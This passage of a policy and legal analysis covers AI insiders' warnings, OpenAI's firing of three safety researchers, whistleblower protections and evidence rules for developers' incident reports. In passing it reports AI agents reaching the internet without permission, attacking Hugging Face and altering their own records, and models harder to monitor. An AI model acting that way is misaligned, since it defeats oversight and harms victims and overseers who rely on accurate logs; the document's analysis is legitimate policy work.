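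Christiano reasoned from OpenAI's published prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, from the way developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible, and from "public evidence from recent incidents". He did not claim to have learned anything in confidence. He also wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, though he thought the whole industry, including OpenAI, was failing to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

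Unlike most people who issue such warnings, Christiano quantified the risk, putting it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 11.5% over the second and third years if the world gets through the first, or roughly 6% a year, so he expects the danger to grow. He cautioned that the figures express his personal beliefs and do not come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

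A 4% chance of catastrophe is extremely serious, and Christiano knows the subject as well as almost anyone. But an official who treated his forecast and the incidents behind it as separate evidence would count the incidents twice. Christiano recommended that the world judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

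The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed two days later, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Other critics reacted similarly, as the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) indicates.

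OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that the decision followed an investigation and was unrelated to their raising safety concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent staff a memo. Koch and his co-authors complain that OpenAI's public statement gave no further evidence. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private for legal reasons, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of evidence.

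The researchers gave their side on 8 October in an open letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different story:

- Korbak worked closely with outside investigators on an inquiry without precedent, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for it. He says he made every effort to follow the rules that existed.
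- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable to monitors. He says that he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared and had reason to think senior leaders supported the work.
- Wang had permission to see an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

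They also denied leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a memo shared with or written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Much of this is compatible with OpenAI's account. Korbak and Balesni do not deny talking to outsiders at length, and Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The dispute is largely about whether OpenAI's rules allowed those conversations. The researchers' remark that the company was developing its policies "in real time" suggests that the rules were unclear, so both sides could be sincere even though they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule.

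News summaries simplified the fired researchers' accusation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports their view that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes them as accusing the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The researchers may have said these things to reporters, but their letter is more careful. In it, they worry that the company's norms are changing and that colleagues no longer know what could get them fired. An official who wants to rely on an insider should therefore read the original statement.

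Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may limit what outsiders learn in future. METR depended on people like Korbak to find out what data existed and get it. If his former colleagues now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, the evaluators may not realise that anything is missing. Silence from OpenAI's staff has also become weaker evidence that they have seen nothing alarming.

### Six tests of a witness

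Lawyers and historians have long experience of judging how far to believe a witness, and six of their questions are useful here. Did the witness see the events or only hear about them? Is the account specific enough to be proved wrong? Do any documents support it? What does the witness gain or lose by giving it? Is it independent of other witnesses' accounts, or do they all rely on the same source? Will the witness repeat it under oath?

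The table applies these questions to Robinson's essay, as Constantin reports it, and to the letter from the three researchers.

| Test | Robinson | Korbak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | Good on OpenAI's transparency work, probably less so on its security | Good on their own actions, poor on why executives fired them |
| Specificity | Low: a judgment about the company's care and pace | High: who had access to which inbox, and who told whom |
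| Documents | None in the quoted passages | None attached, but emails and IT requests should exist |
| Motive | Gave up his job; may gain an audience | Want to clear their names |
| Independence | Cites an incident that was already public | One joint account of three separate sets of events |
| Under oath | No | No |

Robinson's motive is less suspect, since he left by choice and made a point of praising his former colleagues. But probably no record could prove him wrong, because people can disagree indefinitely about how much care is enough. To turn his judgment into evidence, an investigator would have to ask him for specifics, such as which launches went ahead before a safety review was finished, and then look for the relevant documents.

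The three researchers have a strong reason to present themselves well, but OpenAI holds the records that would expose a lie. If Wang never asked IT to remove her access, the company can easily find out. People who expect the other side to check tend to be careful, so the factual details in the letter are probably accurate, even if the researchers left out less favorable ones.

Most of those details concern their dismissal and are weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's models are. The letter's most useful technical evidence is Korbak's passing mention that he looked for the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. He was describing his career, not trying to prove that the drop had happened. According to Koch, OpenAI's own published documentation also describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor. Both sides of a bitter dispute therefore take the drop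 for granted, which usually makes a fact safe to rely on.

When many insiders speak at once, it is easy to misjudge whether their accounts are independent. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", signed the July statement, as did Coxon. Korbak was METR's main technical contact for an investigation whose findings other insiders then cited. A government that listed the statement, the resignations, the letter and METR's report as separate warnings would overstate its evidence. It can avoid this by asking each witness what they knew before they read anyone else's account.

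An oath adds the threat of prosecution for perjury, but officials' ability to ask follow-up questions and demand documents at a formal hearing may matter more. A subpoena can also help a witness who wants to talk but has signed a confidentiality agreement. Coxon was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. Questioning an insider and the companies at the same hearing is a good way to find out which facts they dispute.

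### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, but not many of those who spoke out in 2026. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three dismissed researchers would probably have qualified, but Coxon, a pre-training researcher, probably would not have, even if he had worked for a California developer and seen something alarming there.

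A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting.

An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet without permission in May would have struggled to argue then that this posed a specific danger of mass casualties, although it was a bad sign. The employee might have been safer alleging that the company was not following its own published framework, if the framework was clear enough to show a violation.

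SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to METR, a journalist, or the readers of The Atlantic. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for talking to METR, SB 53 would not have protected those conversations. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees as well, but it mainly protects people who report suspected violations of the law.

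The protection is fairly strong within its limits. A developer may not retaliate for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one, which rules out agreements like the ones OpenAI dropped in 2024. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

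Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The standard is lower here, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This channel provides part of what the 2024 letter asked for. Sharing the reports also creates a dated record that the company's leaders were warned, which could be important evidence if they later said they had not known. But in a small team, a detailed report may reveal who wrote it even without a name.

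Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that advocates had wanted. Earlier drafts covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The change matters because developers hire outside contractors to test their models, and a contractor who finds a serious problem may have the least job security. California's November recommendations would restore protection for contractors.

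From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summaries will at least show whether anyone is using the law.

### Federal and European protection

A federal law could close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. It would cover current and former employees and contractors in every state. They could report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without showing a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. They could report to Congress, regulators or managers. Someone who lost their job for making a report could complain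 to the Department of Labor and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to an AI developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general protections against retaliation have covered people who report suspected breaches of the Act, including contractors, former employees and job applicants.

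An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool too, since the act applies to models that American companies sell in Europe. The AI Office could then ask the company for documents the engineer had described. But if the company found out and fired the engineer, the dispute would most likely go to an American court, where the European protections might do little to help.

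## When a developer's statement counts as an admission

Companies and insiders make most of their statements outside court, in blog posts, reports, messages and interviews. If a government tries to use one of these statements in a lawsuit, the other side will often object that it is hearsay. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on who made the statement and on whose behalf. California sued OpenAI in state court, so California's rules of evidence apply, and they differ from the federal rules on one important point.

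### Why courts admit a company's own words

The hearsay rule mainly protects the chance to cross-examine, and a company can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. It can send witnesses to explain what it meant. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) therefore lets one side in a lawsuit offer the following against the other:

- the opponent's own statements;
- other people's statements that the opponent adopted or showed it believed;
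- statements by people the opponent authorised to speak on the subject;
- statements by the opponent's agents and employees on matters within their jobs, made while they held those jobs;
- statements by the opponent's co-conspirators, made during the conspiracy and to further it.

The committee that drafted the rule wrote that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required", according to the notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The speaker needs no first-hand knowledge and may be giving an opinion. A press officer's statement about an attack can therefore count against the company even if the officer never saw the logs.

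The statement does not have to admit anything, either. In 2011, the committee removed the word "admissions" from the rule's heading because it misled people. If a developer boasts that its monitors caught an intrusion within minutes, and later argues in court that nobody could have detected it, the other side can use the boast, even though it made the company look good at the time.

California's Evidence Code has similar rules. Section 1220 admits a party's own statements, section 1221 admits statements that the party knowingly adopted, and section 1222 admits statements by people the party authorised to speak for it. If OpenAI publicly endorsed one of METR's findings, for example, California could argue that OpenAI had adopted it.

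Some statements aren't hearsay because they aren't offered to prove that what they say is true. Rob Bonta, for example, would offer OpenAI's assurances about its monitoring only to show that OpenAI made them.

A company cannot use these rules to introduce its own statements in its defence. But if Bonta reads out one damaging sentence from a blog post, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets OpenAI introduce the rest of what the post said on the same subject. Federal Rule 106 works similarly.

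A judge can exclude a party admission for reasons other than hearsay. A hearsay exception removes only the hearsay objection, so a privileged document stays out, according to training materials from CCCBA (2024), a county bar association in California. Federal Rule 408 also generally excludes settlement offers, as *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* notes.

### Why an admission does not settle the facts

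A court can admit a statement as evidence and still not believe it. For example, California could offer OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack as an admission about the agents' motive. OpenAI could then present the outside investigators' different explanation and argue that its own post was wrong.

When a company concedes a fact in its formal answer to a lawsuit, it makes a judicial admission, which binds it for the rest of that case. If OpenAI conceded in its answer that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, Bonta would not have to prove that. As long as OpenAI has only told his office this, it can still dispute what the number covers.

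### Statements against interest

The exception for statements against interest rests on reliability. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the statement must have seriously threatened the speaker's money, property or legal position. The speaker need not be a party to the lawsuit but must be unavailable to testify. The California Law Revision Commission explains that California's section 1230 has similar conditions. The section also covers statements that risked making the speaker an object of "hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace".

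The statement must damage the speaker's own interests, and damage to an employer is not enough. In one textbook example, a truck driver says something after a crash that could seriously damage his or her own interests: "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." In another example, from the California Law Revision Commission's *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003), a chauffeur says, "It wasn't my fault; the boss lost his head and grabbed the wheel." The exception does not apply to the chauffeur's statement because it blames the employer and clears the chauffeur.

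An engineer who writes "I switched off the monitor" may be speaking against their own interest, but one who writes "management never gave us a monitor" probably is not. Longer statements often contain both kinds of sentence. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the federal hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that damage the speaker.

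The exception is of little use for a company's official reports, because the people who wrote them can usually testify and the state can offer the reports as party admissions anyway.

### An incident report sent to the state

Suppose a developer reports a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a business that the developer's model attacked then sues. Someone with authority to speak for the company filed the report, so it is a party admission in both federal and California courts, even though the law compelled the company to write it. Corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer could not refuse to report on that ground.

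SB 53 requires a company reporting an incident to explain why the incident qualifies. That explanation may be the most damaging part of the report, because a victim's lawyer could use it as strong evidence against the company. For example, a developer reporting under the deception category would have to explain how its model had deceived it in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

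Medical device makers face a milder version of this problem. They must report when information "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the statute as reprinted by CustomsMobile. A maker that files such a report admits only a suspicion, whereas under SB 53 a company has to reach a conclusion before it reports.

Confidentiality would not necessarily keep these reports out of a lawsuit. The business could ask the developer for its copy during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The state might resist releasing its own copy, because California law protects some information that officials receive in confidence. Bonta could get the reports more easily, because the California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services to send them to other state agencies.

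Developers may redact the frameworks and safety reports that SB 53 requires them to publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. A court could therefore order a company to produce the unredacted version years after the public one appeared.

### An engineer's internal message

Suppose an engineer tells colleagues in a chat channel that AI agents being tested have reached the internet and that the team is letting the test continue. If watching such tests is part of the engineer's job, a federal court can treat the message as the company's admission, even if the engineer had no permission to say it.

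*§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* explains that many older cases required the employee to have "speaking authority", so the truck driver's apology would not have been admissible against the trucking company. Employers seldom authorise anyone to make damaging statements about them, so courts lost a lot of useful evidence. The federal rule abandoned the requirement, but California kept it.

In the 1960s, California's Law Revision Commission proposed a rule close to the federal one, but dropped it after a State Bar committee objected. The committee argued that in complex business cases an employee's unauthorised statement may rest on "faulty knowledge, imperfect observation or inaccurate reporting", and that the employer would have no chance to cross-examine the employee.

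When the commission's staff revisited the question in 2003, they thought the spread of workplace email had strengthened the objection, because employees can write carelessly or rashly. But they warned that excluding such messages could make corporate wrongdoing harder to uncover. Two law professors who had advised the commission, Miguel Méndez and Jack Friedenthal, favoured the federal approach. Friedenthal argued that employees have little reason to tell lies that hurt their employer, because the employer has so much power over them.

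Both arguments apply to AI developers. An engineer who sees one alert may misunderstand what the agents are doing, and a colleague may correct the mistake an hour later. But the engineers who watch the tests are often the first to know that something has gone wrong, and they write to each other before any lawyer has edited their account.

Section 1222 still requires authority, according to Public.law's *Evidence Code section 1222*, verified in November 2026. The authority can be implied, so a message from a chief security officer is much more likely to qualify than one from a junior engineer. However, the section covers statements made "for" the party, which could mean only statements to outsiders. On that reading, even an executive's message to a colleague might not qualify. Méndez thought this limitation was a drafting accident.

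California's lawyers can also call the engineer as a witness, or argue that an incident ticket falls under the hearsay exception for business records. They can also offer the message only to show that someone at the company had received a warning, whether or not it was accurate. That could support Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" early signs of trouble.

New York is closer to the federal approach. Since the end of 2021, section 4549 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules has allowed employees' statements about their work to be used as evidence against their employer. The same chat message could therefore be admissible against a developer in a New York court but not in a California one.

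The AI agents' messages do not fit these categories. The federal rules define the maker of a statement as a person, so text that a model writes by itself is probably not hearsay. It is not clearly the company's statement either, because an "agent" in this part of the law is a person who acts for another, and courts have not treated software as a person. A judge would be more likely to ask whether the log was authentic and reliable. OpenAI might find that hard to show after the attack on Hugging Face, because agents had altered some of their own records.

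### A former employee's interview

A researcher who resigns and then tells a journalist that managers ignored warnings has not made an admission for the company. The federal rule covers only statements employees make while they hold the job, and the company has not authorised the researcher to speak for it. Friedenthal's argument is also weaker here, because a former employer has less power over the speaker.

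Statements made before someone joins a developer are just as difficult to use. Paul Christiano published his warning about "irreversible loss of control" when he was about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He was not yet a director, so California would need another basis for using the warning as evidence of the danger.

The simplest solution is to have the former employee testify, though only about what they know first-hand. If they heard a manager say "let it run", a federal court could admit the manager's words as the company's admission, provided the decision was part of the manager's job.

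Interviews are now more useful when a witness later changes their story. Federal courts used to accept a witness's earlier, contradictory statement as evidence of the facts only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. Otherwise, lawyers could use it only to attack the witness's credibility. An order from the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) removed this requirement from 1 December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that lawyers can now offer any such statement as evidence of the facts, as long as the witness testifies. California already allowed this.

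Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that managers saw safety warnings, but testifies a year later, perhaps after joining another AI company, that they probably did not. A federal jury can now decide that the interview was the true account. Investigators should also ask what the researcher wrote while employed by the developer, because a federal court can admit those messages even after the researcher leaves.

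### When an agency makes the finding

Agencies often have expert staff and no jury, and legislatures have given them looser rules of evidence than courts have. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency consider any oral or documentary evidence at a formal hearing. It requires agencies to exclude evidence that is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious, but does not mention hearsay.

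In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written reports by doctors who did not appear at a hearing could be "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough to support a conclusion. Pedro Perales had applied for disability benefits because of a back injury. His own doctor testified for him, but the agency relied on other doctors' reports. The Court pointed out that those doctors had examined Perales themselves and had no stake in the case, and that he could have had them summoned for questioning but did not ask. Three justices dissented.

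A developer's own report would be admissible even at a trial, so a government does not need *Perales* to rely on it. The decision matters more for evidence from others, such as Hugging Face's timeline or the investigators' account of the attack. A developer that wants to challenge those documents should ask to question the people who wrote them.

California is more demanding. Section 11513 of its Government Code lets agencies consider evidence on which "responsible persons are accustomed to rely in the conduct of serious affairs". But if a party objects in time, hearsay that a civil court would exclude can only supplement or explain other evidence, and cannot support a finding by itself. Whether a developer's statement counts as an admission therefore matters even in a hearing with relaxed rules.

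| Statement | Federal court | California court | Enough by itself at a formal California agency hearing, if the developer objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report | Party admission | Party admission | Yes |
| Engineer's internal message | Party admission if it concerns the engineer's work | Hearsay, unless the engineer had authority to speak for the company or another exception applies | Only if a California court would admit it |
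| Former employee's press interview | Hearsay, unless the speaker testifies and contradicts it | Hearsay, unless the speaker testifies and contradicts it | Usually not |

"Enough" here means only that the evidence could legally support the finding. An agency could still decide that a report was too vague or too old to act on.

### When there is no time for a hearing

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), a case about coal mines, the Supreme Court accepted that an official may have to act in an emergency before holding a hearing. Federal law required the government to order an immediate halt if an inspection found that a mine posed an imminent danger to the public. The operator could then ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

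Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a similar five-day limit. But the mining law relied on an inspector who had visited the mine, and Lieu's bill does not require an inspection, so a court might have less independent evidence to review.

California has a general emergency-order procedure for state agencies that have adopted rules for using it. An agency can grant temporary relief if there is an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. The agency must hear from the company beforehand if practicable, explain the facts behind its decision, and begin a fuller proceeding within 10 days.

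A governor can act with even less formality, without holding a hearing or following the rules of evidence. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency after finding "extreme peril" to people or property that local authorities cannot handle alone. In 2008, a state appeals court upheld Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's proclamation of an emergency over prison overcrowding, which a union of prison officers had challenged. An emergency proclamation alone would not let a governor shut down an AI model, since the shutdown order would also need a basis in law.

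Courts usually review an emergency decision afterwards to ask whether the official had the legal power to make it and a reasonable factual basis for it. They rarely decide for themselves how great the danger was. Presidents have especially wide latitude to declare an emergency, but less to choose how to respond. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because he lacked the authority to take them.

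Judges reviewing a federal agency's decision normally consider only the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency usually can't defend a poorly supported order with logs that turn up a month later. An official who relies on a developer's report should therefore record when it arrived, what it covered and what else they checked. The developer would find it awkward to argue that the official was unreasonable to believe its own report, but it could still argue that the official drew conclusions the report didn't support.

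### Why companies might report less

If every report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, some companies may write less or stay silent. Suppose a company would pay D in extra damages if its report were used as an admission, the fine for failing to report is F, and an unreported incident comes to light with probability q. A company that reports pays D, while one that stays silent pays q(D + F) on average, if it pays both when caught. Reporting is then cheaper only when D is less than qF/(1 − q).

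Under SB 53, the fine F is at most $1 million. If an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the company saves money by reporting only if the admission would cost it less than about $111,000. At a 50% chance, that limit rises to $1 million. For smaller developers, which face no fine under SB 53, staying silent is always cheaper on this calculation. Real companies also care about their reputation, their employees and other laws, but the calculation shows that lawmakers can encourage reporting by protecting reports, raising the fine or making incidents harder to hide.

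Fear of litigation can affect an investigation before anyone decides what to report. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often ran the investigation to keep its results legally privileged. For the same reason, the lawyers limited who could see the findings and sometimes told technical experts not to recommend improvements or write a final report. A company that does this may learn less about its own failure, and so have less to tell the state even if it wants to be candid.

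### Existing protections for safety reports

American law already protects several kinds of safety report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and a federal statute bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages over those accidents. The statute, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, covers every "part of a report of the Board". Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which a court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

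The protection has limits. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* notes that courts may admit the factual portions of a report, but not the board's opinion on the probable cause. Victims can also gather their own evidence from the wreckage and witnesses. The bar covers only claims for damages, so an identical rule for AI incidents might not have applied to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which does not seek damages.

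The NTSB also writes its own reports, so a developer's self-report is more like a report from the maker of a medical device. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 803.16*, such a report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device caused or contributed to the event. Companies often add a similar disclaimer to their forms, according to MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*.

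The rule lets a manufacturer deny that its report concedes fault, but it does not stop a court from reading the report. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a statement can be admissible even if it concedes nothing. The EU code's assurance that reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing" could also leave courts free to read the report.

Congress gave hospitals and their staff stronger protection than it gave manufacturers. Parties to a private lawsuit cannot use a hospital's report about a device unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. The distinction makes sense because a hospital usually reports on someone else's product. A developer that reports on its own model is in the manufacturer's position.

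A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, may be the most useful model. It requires companies to report incidents but bars courts from receiving those reports, or documents created solely to prepare them, as evidence. Ordinary logs and messages remain available, so a victim can still prove what happened without the report.

Aviation also protects people who report by reducing their punishment. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

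The government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details from reports before sharing their contents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives fines and licence suspensions for a violation reported within 10 days if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the person had no recent record of violations. The FAA can still find that the person broke the rules.

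### Do the protections work?

The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people in aviation will describe their own mistakes under these conditions, though not how many they would have described without the protection.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for most incidents they reported and kept their reports confidential. Reports from air traffic controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may account for only part of the rise. But a sixtyfold increase is hard to explain unless controllers had been leaving incidents unreported.

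Most of this evidence concerns individuals, such as air traffic controllers, who risk their careers when they report a mistake. A corporation, by contrast, can treat lawsuits as a business expense. The FAA also lets airlines avoid fines by promptly disclosing and correcting violations, but that programme's record is less reassuring.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed through this programme that 46 of its jets had missed mandatory inspections for cracks. It kept flying them for another nine days, on 1,451 flights. An FAA supervisor had accepted the disclosure and did not pursue the case until two inspectors blew the whistle. Six of the planes had cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

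The FAA had learned of the missed inspections through the airline's disclosure, but the airline and the supervisor had treated the report as a substitute for fixing the problem. Critics of legal shields worry about this, and they also worry that victims may have to prove negligence without the clearest account of what went wrong. The second concern is especially serious for AI, because the victim of an attack often has none of the developer's logs.

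Lawmakers could reduce both problems by attaching conditions to the protection. A developer might keep it only if it reported promptly and truthfully, preserved its logs and stopped the dangerous activity. The protection could cover the developer's summary but not the underlying records, as CIRCIA's does. It could exclude deliberate violations and apply only to damages claims, so a government could still use the report to justify an emergency order.

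### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect

Neither California nor New York has adopted protection of this kind. California's SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but it does not stop a court from using a report as evidence or as an admission. It also does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". Its exception for honest and reasonable statements protects a company from liability for misleading people about catastrophic risk, but does not keep those statements out of other lawsuits.

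The RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) similarly exempts incident reports from public disclosure, even after the new state office passes them to another government body. The office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who could use them to seek penalties.

New York's act does not create a private right to sue over violations, but someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence under existing law and offer the developer's report as evidence. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. The developer could use that argument to explain its report, but not to exclude it.

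New York's office can write rules to carry out the act, so it could perhaps adopt a disclaimer like the one for medical devices. But the legislature would probably have to pass another act to keep reports out of court.

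## How much weight each kind of statement can bear

When the law lets an official consider a developer's statement, the official still has to decide how far to believe it. Past cases offer some guidance, because outsiders often learned later what a company had left out.

| Statement | Speaker | Main interest | Delay | What outsiders could check | Later found missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's crash report, 2023 | Developer, under a legal duty | Keeping its cars on the road | A month until it corrected the report | NHTSA had the full video the same day | The car had dragged the woman |
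| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | Developer | Limiting blame | Three months from the first warnings to their disclosure | The victim's logs, later about 1,300 transcripts | Early warnings, the agents' main motive, altered records |
| OpenAI's published incidents | Developer | Limiting blame | Up to 11 months | Very little | Perhaps 50 or more incidents that it had counted for California |
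| Anthropic's first disclosure of break-ins, July 2026 | Developer | Seeming candid and in control | About seven months for the case it missed | Possibly the victims' records | A fourth break-in, from January |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Developer | Continuing to use and sell its models | A month after the date it describes | METR read a fuller version, but not the underlying evidence | Examples of weak monitoring; how close AI was to doubling the pace of research |
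| Joint statement on cryptography, December 2026 | Two developers | Seeming responsible, and advertising their models | Unknown, since they gave no dates | Security agencies could examine the findings in secret | Nothing so far, though the companies withheld the algorithms and methods |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees, with their employers' support | Influencing policy | None | No specific event | Nothing, since it described no event |
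| Letter from OpenAI's dismissed researchers | Former employees | Clearing their names | About a week | OpenAI's emails and IT records, which outsiders do not have | Not yet known |

In the first five cases, most of the missing facts made the company look worse. Few of the original statements were plainly false, but they left out the most damaging part. The missing facts were usually in the company's records, although the people who wrote the statement did not always know them. Someone outside the company usually helped uncover them by watching a video, sampling messages, issuing a subpoena or, in METR's case, asking Anthropic for transcripts.

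The cases differ most in what the company knew. Cruise's staff discussed the dragging within hours, so a stricter reporting form or a heavier fine might have produced an accurate report. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no penalty could have made it report the attack before then.

Cruise's report and Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk is low also differ in what evidence outsiders already had. NHTSA could have ignored Cruise's report and watched the video, but no outsider has a comparable recording for checking Anthropic's claim.

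These cases cannot show how often companies leave things out. Complete reports attract little attention, and a company that hides something successfully never appears in a comparison like this.

### What a report or a silence is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to raise or lower confidence in the claim.

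The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 situations at AI developers are seriously dangerous, so the chance of serious danger before anyone speaks is 10%. Suppose also that the developers are fairly candid and report danger in 60% of the dangerous situations and 5% of the safe ones. That makes 60 correct reports and 45 false alarms, so a report raises the chance of danger to 60/105, or about 57%. The developers stay silent in 40 dangerous situations and 855 safe ones, so silence lowers the chance to 40/895, or about 4%.

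A secretive developer that reports only 20% of dangerous situations, with the same false-alarm rate as before, produces 20 correct reports and 45 false ones. A report from this developer raises the chance of danger to about 31%, and silence lowers it only to about 9%.

| Reports in dangerous situations | Reports in safe situations | Likelihood ratio of a report | Chance of danger after a report | Chance of danger after silence |
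|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% | 9% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% | 8% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |

A secretive developer's silence barely changes the estimate of danger, because it would probably have been silent anyway. The median reporting rate for drug side effects was even lower, at 6%.

The third row describes a company that rarely reports anything but is almost never wrong when it does. Its silence is still nearly worthless as evidence, but its reports are stronger evidence than the candid developer's.

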